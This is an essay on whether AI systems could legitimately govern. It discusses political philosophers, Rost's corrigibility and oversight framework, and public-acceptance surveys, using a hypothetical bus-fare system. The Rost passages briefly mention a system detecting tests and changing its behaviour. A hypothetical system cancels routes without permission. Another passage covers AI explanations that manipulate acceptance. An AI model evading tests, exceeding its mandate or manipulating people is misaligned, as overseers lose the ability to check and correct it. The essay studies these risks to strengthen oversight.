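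Rost compares AI rule with delegation to courts and central banks. A central bank understands inflation better than most voters do, but anyone can compare inflation with the bank's target, and outside economists can criticise its decisions. Lawyers can likewise criticise a court's published reasons. Rost argues that delegation works because the legislature or the voters can monitor the institution, assess it and take its power back. But a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at almost everything, might understand its supervisors much better than they understood it.

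He also argues that separate checks would start to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the machine. Auditors, judges and journalists normally catch different mistakes. If they all had to rely on the machine's own explanation of its accounts, they could all miss the same mistake.

People can probably check a machine much cleverer than they are when the task is narrow, the aim is clear and the result is public. A chess player can't follow everything a modern chess program does, but can easily see who won. Few political results are as clear as checkmate, however. On Raz's view, greater capability makes a machine's service more valuable but can also make it harder to verify, so beyond some point a more capable machine could have a weaker claim to authority.

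### Legislators chosen by lot

Someone who cares only about results might object to elections for reasons unrelated to machines. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero worries that rich and powerful groups can influence elected politicians enough to get laws in their own favour. He proposes "lottocracy", in which randomly chosen citizens make the laws. Each legislature would cover a single issue, such as agriculture or tax, and have about 300 members serving three-year terms, with 100 new members joining each year. Members would hear from experts before deciding. Bribing a member would be a poor investment, since no member would have much power or keep it for long.

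Guerrero argues that choosing lawmakers by lottery could do better than elections at responding to what the public wants and producing good policy. Slater (2025) points out in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that if these two measures determine who should make the laws, a good enough AI should replace the lottery too.

He imagines a system called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, which designs laws from data about everyone's wishes and values. Politicians start adopting its proposals because they are better than their own. When a politician ignores its advice and things go badly, the angry citizens hold a referendum and agree to follow Landru automatically. Landru can respond to a change in public opinion at once instead of waiting for an election, and it costs less than 300 legislators.

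Slater concludes that the two measures leave out what he calls authorization, so he does not conclude that Landru should rule. If an assistant orders new office furniture without permission, his employer can feel wronged even if she was about to ask him to order it. Similarly, a society loses some autonomy if it does not choose its laws, even if they are the ones it would have chosen. Slater would let an AI draft laws as long as the community could authorize them, perhaps by a vote. People would also have to understand a law well enough to authorize it, so he thinks the AI must be able to explain its decisions.

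But the citizens in Slater's story did vote for Landru. He considers a similar case in which the employer has told her assistant to make important decisions for her. The assistant does not wrong her by making them, but she may still feel that something is missing because she did not make them herself. This is a much weaker complaint, and it applies to elected governments too. Voters don't approve each law parliament passes, and few could explain the national budget. If a general election can authorise a parliament's decisions, it is hard to see why a referendum could not authorise a machine's.

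The difference may be that a parliament has to ask voters for their consent again, while Landru's referendum had no end date. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorization, and that authorization would become unconditional under a superintelligence because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement. A new referendum every four years would help only if people could realistically vote no. They would need enough independent information to judge the machine, and enough trained officials to govern without it.

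A supporter of lotteries could also resist Slater's argument by defending them on grounds of equality instead of results. Everyone has the same chance of becoming a legislator, and legislators go back to living under the laws they made. But if 20 such legislatures took in a total of 2,000 people a year from 50 million adults, each adult would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of serving at some point in 50 years. Most people would never make a law under either system, but under a lottery the lawmakers would be other citizens, chosen from a pool that included everyone.

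### How much should capability count?

Suppose the hardship fund system halves evictions during its limited term, and nobody finds a serious error. How much this adds to its legitimacy depends on one's view of what makes rule legitimate.

| View | What the result adds | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| The authority tenet | A right to run the fund | Nothing more is needed |
| Raz's service conception | Strong support, because people can check the evictions | Support for decisions whose results people can't check |
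| Brennan's competence principle | Good evidence that the system is not disqualified | A positive right to run the fund |
| Estlund's competence gap | Little, unless people were deciding disastrously without it | Proof that people fall below the threshold |
| Slater's authorization | A good reason for people to authorise the system | The authorization itself |
| Donahue's objection | Nothing, but the objection hardly applies to one fund | An opportunity for collective achievement |

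The result would count for much less if the government wanted the system to rule without override. Citizens could not check its record on decisions such as whether to fight a war, so Raz's view would give little support for its rule. Brennan's principle would still remove only one objection, and Donahue's objection would apply in full. Estlund's competence gap might justify letting the machine prevent a catastrophe that people were about to cause, but not letting it decide everything afterwards. Of these views, only the authority tenet would let test results alone give a machine the right to rule, and testers can't show that the tenet is true.

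## What are people owed by a machine that decides for them?

Suppose a city council lets an AI system set bus fares four times a year. The council tells it to get as many passenger journeys as it can from an annual subsidy of €20 million, and to charge no more than €3 for a single ticket. One spring the system raises the fare from the outer estates from €1.80 to €2.40 and cuts the city-centre fare from €1.80 to €1.50. A cleaner who commutes from one of the estates 20 days a month now pays €24 more a month.

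If good results don't give a machine the right to decide, the cleaner can ask why her fare went up, who will answer for it and whether anybody could have stopped it. She can ask these questions even if tests show that the system's fares fill more seats than any the council's staff could devise. Political theorists call these demands publicity, accountability and non-domination. A city can turn each into a requirement that an assessor can check.

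### Publicity

Publicity requires that people can know the reasons for decisions that bind them. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose view Rost summarises, thinks institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. If a housing estate gets a fair deal but none of its residents can tell, the decision still falls short of this standard.

A decision can fail this requirement because it has no proper reason, or because people can't find the reason out. Machine learning systems, which learn patterns from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, can fail in both ways. Their grounds for a decision are statistical. An inspector is allowed to fine a passenger who has no ticket, but not to fine her because people of her age who board at her stop often travel without one. The grounds are also hard to discover. A trained model may contain billions of numbers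 that nobody can read as rules, and its supplier may keep even those secret.

The statistical problem matters less for fares than for fines. A fare applies to everyone who makes the journey, so the council can properly base it on how passengers in general respond to prices. But secrecy and complexity matter as much for fares as for fines, because they stop residents from telling whether the system still serves the council's aims.

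The council could give public reasons for using the system, rather than for each fare, and have people decide appeals. That would help, but an appeals officer who can't find out why the fare rose can only judge whether €2.40 seems reasonable.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) derives a duty to explain from the nature of power. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Such power threatens their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves together. Good results may outweigh this threat but don't remove it. It is removed only if the right people hold the power and use it in the right way, and citizens can tell that they do.

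Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret program to choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. She is a constable, but she can't prove it, and the passer-by has no more reason to obey her than to obey an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

On this view the council owes an explanation to the whole city as well as to the cleaner. It doesn't have to explain every fare unprompted, but it must be able to do so when someone asks, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. It also doesn't have to explain the mathematics inside the model. For bus fares, Lazar's argument suggests that an assessor should check whether residents can find out:

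- what the system aims for, including the value judgements in its design, such as counting a shopper's two-stop trip as equal to a cleaner's commute;
- what data it uses, so that people can object to data that have no place in the decision;
- whether two estates with the same costs and passenger numbers would get the same fare;
- whether a small change in the data would have produced a very different fare;
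- who authorised each step, all the way back to the council's vote.

Human officials have hidden reasons too. A transport officer might dislike the estates, or might have chosen €2.40 because it looked about right, and her report would mention neither. Lazar replies that an explanation doesn't require reading the officer's mind. Her office can show what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and whether she had the authority to decide. This is a good reply, but if such an account is enough for the officer, the council can also give one for a system whose inner workings nobody understands. Lazar accepts this, and thinks such explanations are already technically possible.

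A harder objection comes from medicine, where most patients would prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a weaker one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has randomised trials, and that patients have good reason to trust their doctors and share interests with them. The bus system has some of these advantages. The council can try different fares in randomly chosen zones and count the journeys, whereas a court that detains a defendant never learns what he would have done if released. But the supplier's interests may differ from the passengers', especially if its fee rises with ticket sales.

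### How much to disclose

Publishing everything might not help the cleaner much. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (2020), de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht describe a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's request and says, "Computer says no." They point out that turning the screen round to show the claimant the algorithm would only make the scene more absurd.

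One proposal is for public bodies to publish the justification for a decision and name the person responsible, but keep much of the process private. People can use a page of reasons more easily than a mass of code. Councillors who work in private can also ask basic questions about the software and change their minds without embarrassment. Outsiders have less chance to game a system whose code they haven't seen, and auditors and researchers could still examine the system.

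De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht examine what makes people *regard* a decision as legitimate, and say their analysis rests on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses". A justification can satisfy people without being true. They consider the danger that officials will invent respectable reasons after deciding, but reply that having to justify a decision in public makes people decide more carefully. They cite research finding that lobbyists in the European Union had to offer serious arguments even behind closed doors.

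That evidence is about people who care what others think of them. An official who expects to defend a fare may choose a more defensible one. But if a program has already chosen the fare when a language model writes the justification, the writing doesn't affect the choice, and the model could justify a fare of €1.20 just as fluently.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Suppose the system raised outer fares because it had learned that people on the estates, many of whom have no car, keep travelling when prices go up. The council had told it to get the most journeys from a fixed subsidy, and it does that by charging more to passengers who have no alternative and less to those who might otherwise walk or drive. The council then announces that outer fares rose because outer routes cost more to run. The cost figures are accurate, but they are not why the system raised the fares.

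The stated reason might show that the fare is defensible, but it doesn't satisfy publicity as Lazar understands it, because residents can't tell from it how the city reached the decision. The cleaner would also waste her effort disputing it. She could prove that her route costs no more than a central one, win the argument, and still face an equally high fare next quarter. She would never get to object to the real reason, which is that the city charges most to the people with the least choice.

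Testers could check the stated reason by rerunning the system on the same data, changing only the cost of running the outer routes so that it matches the cost of the central ones. If the fare still came out at €2.40, cost was not the reason. Nobody can rerun a human transport officer's decision this way. The test is imperfect because facts are often correlated. Deleting car ownership from the data may not change the fare if the model can infer ownership from postcodes, and Lazar warns of the same difficulty in tests for racial bias.

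A stated reason can also become the real one if people adopt the machine's proposal on their own grounds. The council's transport committee might check the cost figures and approve the proposed €2.40 fare because of them. The published reason would then be the committee's actual reason, however the machine arrived at its proposal. But this is true only if the committee would have rejected the fare if the costs had been equal.

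### Accountability

Rost follows the scholar Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts. Outsiders must have information about what the decision-maker did. A competent body must be able to debate the decision and demand a justification. That body must also be able to impose consequences if the answer is unsatisfactory. A central bank, for example, publishes its minutes, its governor answers questions in parliament, and politicians can decline to reappoint her. If the minutes are vague, the questioning can partly make up for it.

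For the bus system, the information should come from the ticket machines rather than the supplier's summary. The debate needs a council committee with the power to summon people. The committee could also question the software, but someone would have to check the software's answers like any other output.

Imposing consequences on a machine is the difficult part. A city can switch off one system and buy another, so Rost goes a little too far in writing that replacing staff has no analogue when the decision-maker isn't a person. But unlike a new minister, who is at least a different person, a new system from the same supplier may be much the same model with the same faults.

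Dismissing an official warns her colleagues, but switching off one bus-fare program doesn't make other programs more careful. A fine wouldn't deter a program either, because it has no money to lose. Engineers can retrain it, but that is closer to repair than punishment. To deter anyone, a sanction has to fall on the people and firms behind the system. For example, if a fault overcharges 5,000 commuters by €24 a month for three months, the contract could require the supplier to refund the €360,000 and give up part of its fee.

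The people involved may then blame one another. The bus company miscounted passengers, the supplier chose a model that was sensitive to miscounts, and the council approved both. Lazar therefore wants explanations to show what each person contributed to the outcome. The Albanian Constitutional Court's rule that an official stays responsible for what she does through a system also prevents a gap in responsibility. But it may leave a junior officer answering for fares she could neither understand nor change. That would be unfair to her and put little pressure on the supplier. An assessor should check that whoever faces the sanction also had the power to prevent the mistake.

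### Non-domination

As Rost explains, the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that no agent has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in your life, whether or not it ever does. Pettit would say that a tenant whose landlord may evict her whenever he likes isn't free. Even if the landlord is kind and has never evicted anyone, she has reason to keep quiet about the damp.

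A benevolent ruler that nobody can overrule fails this test. Suppose the bus system has charged fair fares for ten years and no one can change them. The system has treated passengers well, but they depend entirely on it continuing to do so. More evidence that it will use its power well wouldn't answer Pettit's objection, which is that nobody else controls that power. He also requires citizens to share the control equally, because if only the mayor could overrule the system, passengers would depend on the mayor instead.

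Lazar doubts that non-domination is the right ideal. He thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to remove every possibility of interference, and would rather reduce the risk of it. A city council could always abolish its buses next year, for example, but passengers can accept that if the risk is small. He also thinks the ideal lumps together concerns about freedom, equality and self-government that are clearer when separate. He still says people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, because they aren't the dictator's equals and don't govern themselves.

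A bus-fare program may also be unable to dominate anyone. A flood can ruin a family without dominating them, because a flood isn't an agent. If the program isn't one either, the power belongs to whoever can rewrite it, who may be an engineer at the supplier who can change every fare in the city overnight. An assessor should therefore find out who can update the program as well as who can overrule it.

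The override also has to work in practice, as Rost stresses. The council might have a legal right to reverse any fare within 14 days but receive the figures on day 13. The cleaner also needs her own way to challenge the fare, such as an appeal to a panel that can set it aside, because a helpline that only records her complaint gives her no control.

### Rost's six dimensions

In April 2026, Rost added three more demands to these, corrigibility, subsidiarity and resilience, to assess any proposal to let an AI system govern. Corrigibility, a term from AI safety research, means that people can correct the system or shut it down. Subsidiarity means that a higher authority decides only what lower ones can't handle effectively. Resilience means that the failure of one part doesn't bring down the rest. He applied all six demands to a hypothetical system far more capable than any human institution.

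| Dimension | What an assessor would ask | Rost's verdict on the far abler system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess its reasons? | Fails structurally; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must someone answer for it and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | Fails structurally; needs new political theory |
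| Subsidiarity | Does it keep to what lower levels can't do? | Fails structurally; better design may help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails structurally; better design may help |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself rather than from a particular design. He assumes, favourably, that the system tries to do its job, has a limited mandate that people must periodically renew, and is legally subject to human override. It still fails on legitimacy because its reasoning is incomprehensible as well as opaque. Better tools might reveal the reasoning, but people couldn't follow it even if they saw every step, whereas a diligent reader can follow a 200-page judgment.

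The system fails on subsidiarity because three pressures would widen its mandate, and all of them could affect a much more modest system. The council might be so pleased with the fares that it voted to let the system set parking charges too, then road tolls. In a fuel shortage, the system might cancel routes without permission, and the council might approve afterwards because the cancellations had worked. Fares are also hard to separate from timetables, since a cheap ticket is little use if the bus is full. None of these steps has to be undemocratic, but the council could end up deciding very little transport policy itself.

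The verdict on legitimacy in Rost's preprint follows almost directly from its description of the system. If people can't follow the system's reasoning, they can't assess its reasons. Rost anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that his framework isn't rigged to fail everything, since it gives mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. But people run all those institutions, so the mixed results don't show that a machine of this kind could ever have passed. Someone who judged legitimacy purely by outcomes would start from different criteria, though Rost argues that such a person would struggle to check the outcomes independently.

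His finding of four structural failures is also milder than it first sounds, because he thinks better institutions might repair two of them. For example, several AI systems could check one another, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. He leaves corrigibility off the list of structural failures only because engineers might one day achieve it, which they haven't yet done.

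### A scale from strong to failing

Rost requires a proposal to satisfy every dimension. He admits that existing institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly, and a strict assessor might have to reject some of them too. A second preprint from the same month, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), replaces pass or fail with four ratings: strong, adequate, strained and failing. Rost uses them to rate six arrangements for overseeing powerful technology, including the American regulator of medical devices, the EU's AI Act and the voluntary promises of leading AI companies. Although he rates overseers rather than machines in office, the same scale could suit both.

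The medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), does best, with strong accountability and corrigibility, largely because it can order recalls. The voluntary promises fail on four dimensions because the companies write their own standards and judge their own compliance. Rost argues that disclosure can remedy ordinary secrecy, such as the trade secret behind the COMPAS risk scores. Disclosure helps much less when an organisation interprets its own disclosures, or when a system detects a test and changes its behaviour in response.

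Rost suggests that legitimacy and non-domination weaken first as systems become more capable, because they depend on people understanding what a system does. Corrigibility depends more on good institutions, since a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the machine. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases and corrigibility in three, a difference of one case. The most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest overseers, and Rost acknowledges that he can't separate the effects of capability from those of weak oversight.

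Rost did all the rating himself, using a framework he had designed, and he runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI. He publishes the indicators for each rating so that others can check his work, and at least one rating looks doubtful. He rates the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies' consent, as failing on corrigibility because it can't force a company to change anything. He rates the companies' own promises as only strained, because companies can correct themselves. But under his indicators an arrangement fails if no external mechanism can correct or halt the system, and that describes the promises at least as well as it describes the institute. He concedes that a reviewer could rate the promises as failing. Until several people have rated the same cases independently, the scale is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

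### Rating the bus-fare system

The city could buy the same software under two different contracts. Under a *closed* contract, the supplier keeps its method secret, takes complaints by telephone, and alone can change a fare until the contract ends in three years. Under an *open* contract, the council publishes the aims, the data and the results of the rerun tests, and a by-law lets it restore the old fares within a day. After a year, an assessor using Rost's indicators might rate the two like this:

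| Dimension | Closed contract | Open contract |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained: the council voted for the system, but its criteria are secret | Adequate: the stated reasons pass the rerun test, though few residents could repeat it |
| Accountability | Failing: nobody can summon the supplier | Adequate: a committee can question the supplier and order refunds, as it has done once for a small error |
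| Corrigibility | Failing: nobody outside the firm can stop a fare | Strong: the council has used its by-law twice |
| Non-domination | Failing: a complaint can't change a fare | Strained: an independent panel hears appeals, but residents need an expert to argue about the data |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate: fares are a matter for the city | Adequate: fares are a matter for the city |
| Resilience | Failing: there is no backup | Adequate: the old fares stay in force if the system breaks down, and officers have practised taking over |

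The fares could be identical under both contracts, so the ratings don't depend on how well the system chooses. Most of the improvements are fairly ordinary. The council could raise the rating for non-domination by paying for an adviser to help residents with appeals. It could also copy an FDA practice that Rost admires, in which the agency and a device's maker agree in advance which later changes won't need a new review. For example, the bus supplier might be free to retrain its model on new passenger counts, but need a council vote before adding data about passengers' incomes.

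A new system can't get several of the strong ratings on this scale, because they require a record of use. Even the open contract couldn't have received them on its first day. This requirement seems right for an override, which people should see working before they rely on it. Bus fares are also an easy case, because ticket machines count the journeys and the council can reverse a fare quickly.

Even under the open contract, the council must still decide whether a commute should count for more than a shopping trip. If the cleaner persuades it that people without cars shouldn't pay the most, and 5,000 commuters like her get their old fare back, the council will have to raise about €1.44 million a year from other passengers or taxpayers, who will also be entitled to ask for reasons.

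## Would people accept a machine's decisions, and would that settle the matter?

Suppose the city council surveys its bus passengers, and 70% say they are happy for the AI system to set fares. The cleaner still pays €24 more a month, and the survey doesn't answer her questions. But the result is useful to the council, because passengers who reject the system can refuse to pay, file more appeals than the panel can handle, or vote out the councillors who bought it. Any other conclusion depends on what the survey asked and why people answered as they did.

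### What surveys have asked

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) surveyed 2,769 adults online in nine European countries, China and the United States. It asked how they would feel about having fewer parliamentarians and giving the spare seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In January 2021, 51% of Europeans were in favour, but only 16% strongly. The university announced that over half of Europeans supported replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms, although the question was about replacing only some of them.

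The wording makes it easy to say yes, because some people want fewer politicians whatever happens to the seats, and because the question assumes that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, which an assessor would have to check. Results varied widely by country, from 66% in favour in Spain and 75% in China to 60% against in the United States. With only about 250 people per country, each figure could easily be off by six points, but that is too little to explain the differences between countries.

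Two years earlier, about a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. Support may have grown since then, but the two questions are too different to show whether it did.

More recent surveys have found less enthusiasm. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 (*American Trends Panel W173*, 2025). Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 60% opposed AI having a role in decisions about how to govern the country, while 74% wanted it to play a role in weather forecasting and 70% in detecting financial crime.

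The newest figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI. The ninth round, in 2026, involved 1,103 people in 69 countries. They were mostly young and urban, and the organisation warns that they are not a representative sample of any country.

| Survey | What the question described | In favour |
|---|---|---|
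| IE University, 2019 | AI making important decisions about running the country | About 25% |
| IE University, 2021 | An algorithm taking some seats in parliament to maximise your interests | 51% |
| IE University, 2021 | AI, not a human, deciding on your welfare payments | 30% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026 | AI making community decisions on your behalf | 3.7% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026 | AI helping you understand the issues while you decide | 49.7% |

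In the 2021 survey, more Europeans were willing to give an algorithm seats in parliament than to let AI decide on their own welfare payments. This is odd, since a parliament has far more power than a benefits clerk. People may be more careful about their own money than about parliament, or the promise to maximise their interests may have persuaded them.

The 3.7% is weaker evidence against machines than it seems, because only 8.4% wanted another human to make community decisions for them. Most people were rejecting the idea of anyone deciding on their behalf. Governments make such decisions every day, and respondents weren't asked whether they would rather have a parliament or a machine make them.

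In response to another 2026 question, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, about ten times as many as wanted AI to decide. Many people therefore seem to accept Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't make someone the boss. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. They were more open to AI applying existing rules, and a third would rather have it do so quickly than have a longer meeting in person.

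At least 45% of every demographic group supported the explanation that humans should decide because they have to live with the result and AI does not. As it stands, this argument would also rule out a wealthy housing minister who will never live on housing benefit, although the minister can lose office over decisions about it.

### Who made the decision?

Survey respondents can imagine whatever kind of AI they like, but in an experiment researchers can describe the same decision to everyone and change only who made it. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich did this in April 2019 with 572 members of a German volunteer panel, publishing the results in 2020. Everyone read about the European Union's annual budget and saw the same pie chart of spending. One group read that EU politicians had set the budget, another that AI had set it alone, and a third that AI had proposed it and politicians had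 passed it. Participants rated the process and the budget on scales from 1 to 5. The table compares the two AI versions with the politicians-only version.

| What people rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Fairness of the process | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Likelihood of achieving the EU's goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
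| Acceptance of the budget | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

The last row is the most interesting, because people were less willing to accept the same budget when they thought a machine had chosen it.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, concludes from this experiment that people consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. This slightly overstates the result. AI alone scored 3.15 out of 5 for achieving the EU's goals, above the middle of the scale, and the politicians scored only 1.90 for giving citizens a chance to take part. The volunteers were also unusually well educated, and they read only that the AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results, with no explanation of what "optimal" meant.

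A follow-up published in April 2026, *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), surveyed 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. The survey took place in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. In one version AI proposed the sites, using data that included how far local people accepted turbines, and in the other a citizens' council did. A regional authority made the final decision in both. People thought the council gave citizens slightly more say, but there was no detectable difference in how fair the process seemed, how well they thought it would work or whether they accepted the decision. Quoting a minister who described energy as a weapon made no significant difference to the comparison.

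This is encouraging for AI as an adviser, especially as Lünich and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. People may dislike the idea in general but still accept a particular use. But the readers may not have noticed much difference between the two versions. They rated technology's role at about 3.6 out of 5 when AI proposed the sites and 3.2 when the council did. In the 2019 experiment, the equivalent scores for automation were 4.2 when AI proposed the budget and 2.1 when politicians set it alone. The researchers also point out that they compared two whole arrangements, so the difference in citizens' say may come from removing the council rather than adding AI.

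### Why people accept or reject a machine

Both experiments suggest that people care whether a human has the final say. But participants read only that politicians or officials would approve the AI's proposals, not how carefully they would check them. Researchers could tell half the participants that the officials, like the Polish clerks, hardly ever question a proposal, and see whether acceptance falls. If it did, the acceptance in these experiments would depend partly on participants overestimating how carefully humans check the AI's proposals.

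People also judge a decision-maker by whether they like the decision. Lünich and colleagues cite several studies in which people who disliked a court's ruling also thought the court less legitimate. In a tax experiment that Engel and two colleagues published in 2024, people similarly seemed to want a say mainly to get the result they preferred. They were also more honest about paying the tax when they had more influence, so giving people a say can have practical benefits even when they want it only for the result.

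If people value having a say mainly because it gets them the results they want, they might accept a machine that produced those results without consulting them. That may work when people want similar things, as Engel's participants mostly did. Tenants and taxpayers are less likely to agree when a government sets housing benefit, and whichever side kept losing would probably want to have a say again.

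Some of the support for machines may be dislike of politicians. When IE University asked what would most improve people's belief in democracy, Europeans on average put ending corruption first, and Rama promised that Diella would end it. A voter sick of bribery might welcome a machine, but might equally welcome a judge or 300 citizens chosen by lot. A survey that offers only politicians or AI can't show whether people want AI or just want someone other than politicians.

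The Global Dialogues show how easily such results can be exaggerated when repeated. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that "the global public" consistently said in 2025 that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, puts the share who said so at 37%, a minority. The organisation's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the same year, puts it at 58% for *local* elected representatives. People may think less of local politicians, but the review doesn't explain the difference, so the 58% should be treated with some caution. The 36.6% from 2026 is almost the same as Agnew's figure, even though AI systems had become much more capable.

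### Legitimacy as recognition

If the surveys had instead found that 90% of people were happy for a machine to govern, then on one view the machine would have nearly all the legitimacy that any government has.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. Social media shows how this differs from being useful. Platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but users still asked why a handful of companies should decide who gets heard. The article argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy for the same reason, and that regulators should pursue public recognition as a separate aim. It proposes three principles:

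- *Integration*: institutions that people already regard as authoritative should set the rules.
- *Familiarity*: the rules and reasons should come in a form that people know and trust.
- *Contestation*: people should be able to get an impartial second look at a decision, and a remedy if it was wrong.

For the hardship fund, this might mean that parliament sets the aims, tenants get a letter like any other benefits letter, and an ordinary tribunal hears appeals. But copying the outward form of public institutions is not enough. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions and publishes reasons, much as a court does. The article accepts that the board can make the way Meta moderates speech more acceptable, but not that it can justify Meta having that power at all.

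This view is attractive because it takes people's own judgement seriously. It is hard to see how a government could rely on a philosopher's theory of who ought to rule, however excellent, if nobody in the country believed it.

People can accept rule that wrongs them. Some people who paid the false debts raised by Australia's Robodebt scheme probably did so out of fear, but others may well have believed the letters and thought the government was entitled to the money. If legitimacy were only a matter of belief, the scheme would have been legitimate, but only towards the people it fooled. Stone and Mittelstadt reject public belief as the test for much the same reason.

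High approval can also come from people who have nothing to lose. If a system pleases 900 residents of a town by closing the only clinic used by the other 100, a survey will show 90% approval. Treating approval as the standard could also reward secrecy. Engel warns that transparency can reduce trust, because people hear about occasional mistakes. An agency that published its error rate might therefore look less legitimate than one that hid a higher rate.

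Someone who sees legitimacy as recognition could reply that only informed recognition counts. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* seems to lean towards this view, since it objects to opaque systems partly because they stop people from forming *justified* beliefs about them. The reply is sensible, but it gives up part of the original view, because something other than the belief itself must determine whether the belief is justified. Acceptance is then only evidence of legitimacy, and other evidence can outweigh it.

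If people refused to accept a machine's decisions, that would not settle the matter either. People have refused to accept good judges because they were women, and some may reject a good machine out of similar prejudice. Still, imposing a system on people who don't want it needs a much stronger justification than withholding one from people who do.

### A system nobody has lived under

Almost nobody who answered these surveys has lived under a machine that makes political decisions, and acceptance may fall once people are directly affected. In the wind turbine study, Lünich and colleagues report that about half of Germans accept wind farms on land in general, but the share falls to 35% when the wind farm is within 500 metres of their home.

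Experience could also make people more favourable. Someone who dreads a machine running the hardship fund may stop worrying after two years of getting the right payment on time. The Collective Intelligence Project expects that attitudes to handing decisions to machines may change.

The randomised pilot of the hardship fund would be a good opportunity to find out. Researchers could survey tenants before it began and again after a year, in the 20 towns where the system decided and the 20 where officials did. They should report separately the answers of tenants who were refused help, because their acceptance is the hardest to win. Suppose 80% of all tenants approve of the decisions in both groups of towns, but among those refused help, 45% think the process was fair where officials decided and only 25% where the system did. The overall approval rates would not show that difference.

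### Approval that a system produces itself

Acceptance is even weaker evidence if the system helped to produce it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a tool in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of a policy issue, and a display shows those experiences alongside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 people faced decisions that went against their own preferences. Those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views.

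Fulay's aim is a good one, because democracies depend on losers accepting the result. Hearing why a neighbour voted the other way is a fair reason to feel better about losing. But the experiment also shows that a display can make people more willing to accept a decision without improving the decision itself. A less scrupulous operator could show only the most moving stories from one side, or make them up.

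Governments have always tried to manage how people see them, and Engel expects them to use AI for this, particularly by tailoring information to each person. The bus system could tell shopkeepers that cheaper central fares bring in customers, and tell the cleaner that her bus is now more punctual. Both messages could be true while omitting that the city charges the most to the people with the least choice. A politician can do this too, but rivals will point out the omission. If residents also get most of their information from AI systems, fewer of them may hear from those rivals. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 47% of participants in the 2025 Global Dialogues said talking to chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs.

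People may also misjudge whom they are trusting. Agnew reports that 36.9% distrusted AI companies but only 15.5% distrusted AI chatbots, although the companies build the chatbots and can change their output.

An assessor could test whether a system's explanations help people judge its decisions or just persuade people to accept them. The council could show passengers two fare changes, one sound and one based on a planted error. Suppose 50% accept the sound change and 30% accept the flawed one when given no explanation. If the system's explanations raise these figures to 70% and 50%, they have made people more willing to accept both changes but no better at telling them apart. If the figures become 70% and 15%, the explanations have helped people tell the changes apart. Testers should write the flawed cases and choose the passengers without the system's help.

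This test works only for opinions that people form quickly. A system that had explained its fares to the whole city for ten years might have changed which fares residents consider fair, and the city would have no unexposed residents to compare them with. The hardship fund would be easier to assess, because the government would have kept five towns under human officials.

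## Who should make the judgement?

By the end of its two-year term, the hardship fund system has made 840 monthly decisions across 35 towns. In one possible outcome, none was a grave error, evictions fell 12% further than in the five towns where officials still made the decisions, and rural tenants got somewhat less help than before. Someone must then decide whether to renew the system's authority, and at least seven bodies could claim the right to do so.

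| Candidate | What it can know | Its interest in the answer | Standing to bind others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Most about the system, little about the tenants | It sells the system | None |
| The ministry that wants the system | How the fund works and where officials go wrong | It has spent money and promised savings | Only within its legal powers |
| An independent regulator or auditor | As much as its access and staff allow | Little, unless the developer pays it | Whatever a statute gives it |
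| A court | What the two sides put before it | Usually none | Strong on legality, weak on whether the evidence is good enough |
| The legislature | What experts tell it in the time it has | The governing party tends to back its ministers | Strong, because it can pass a law |
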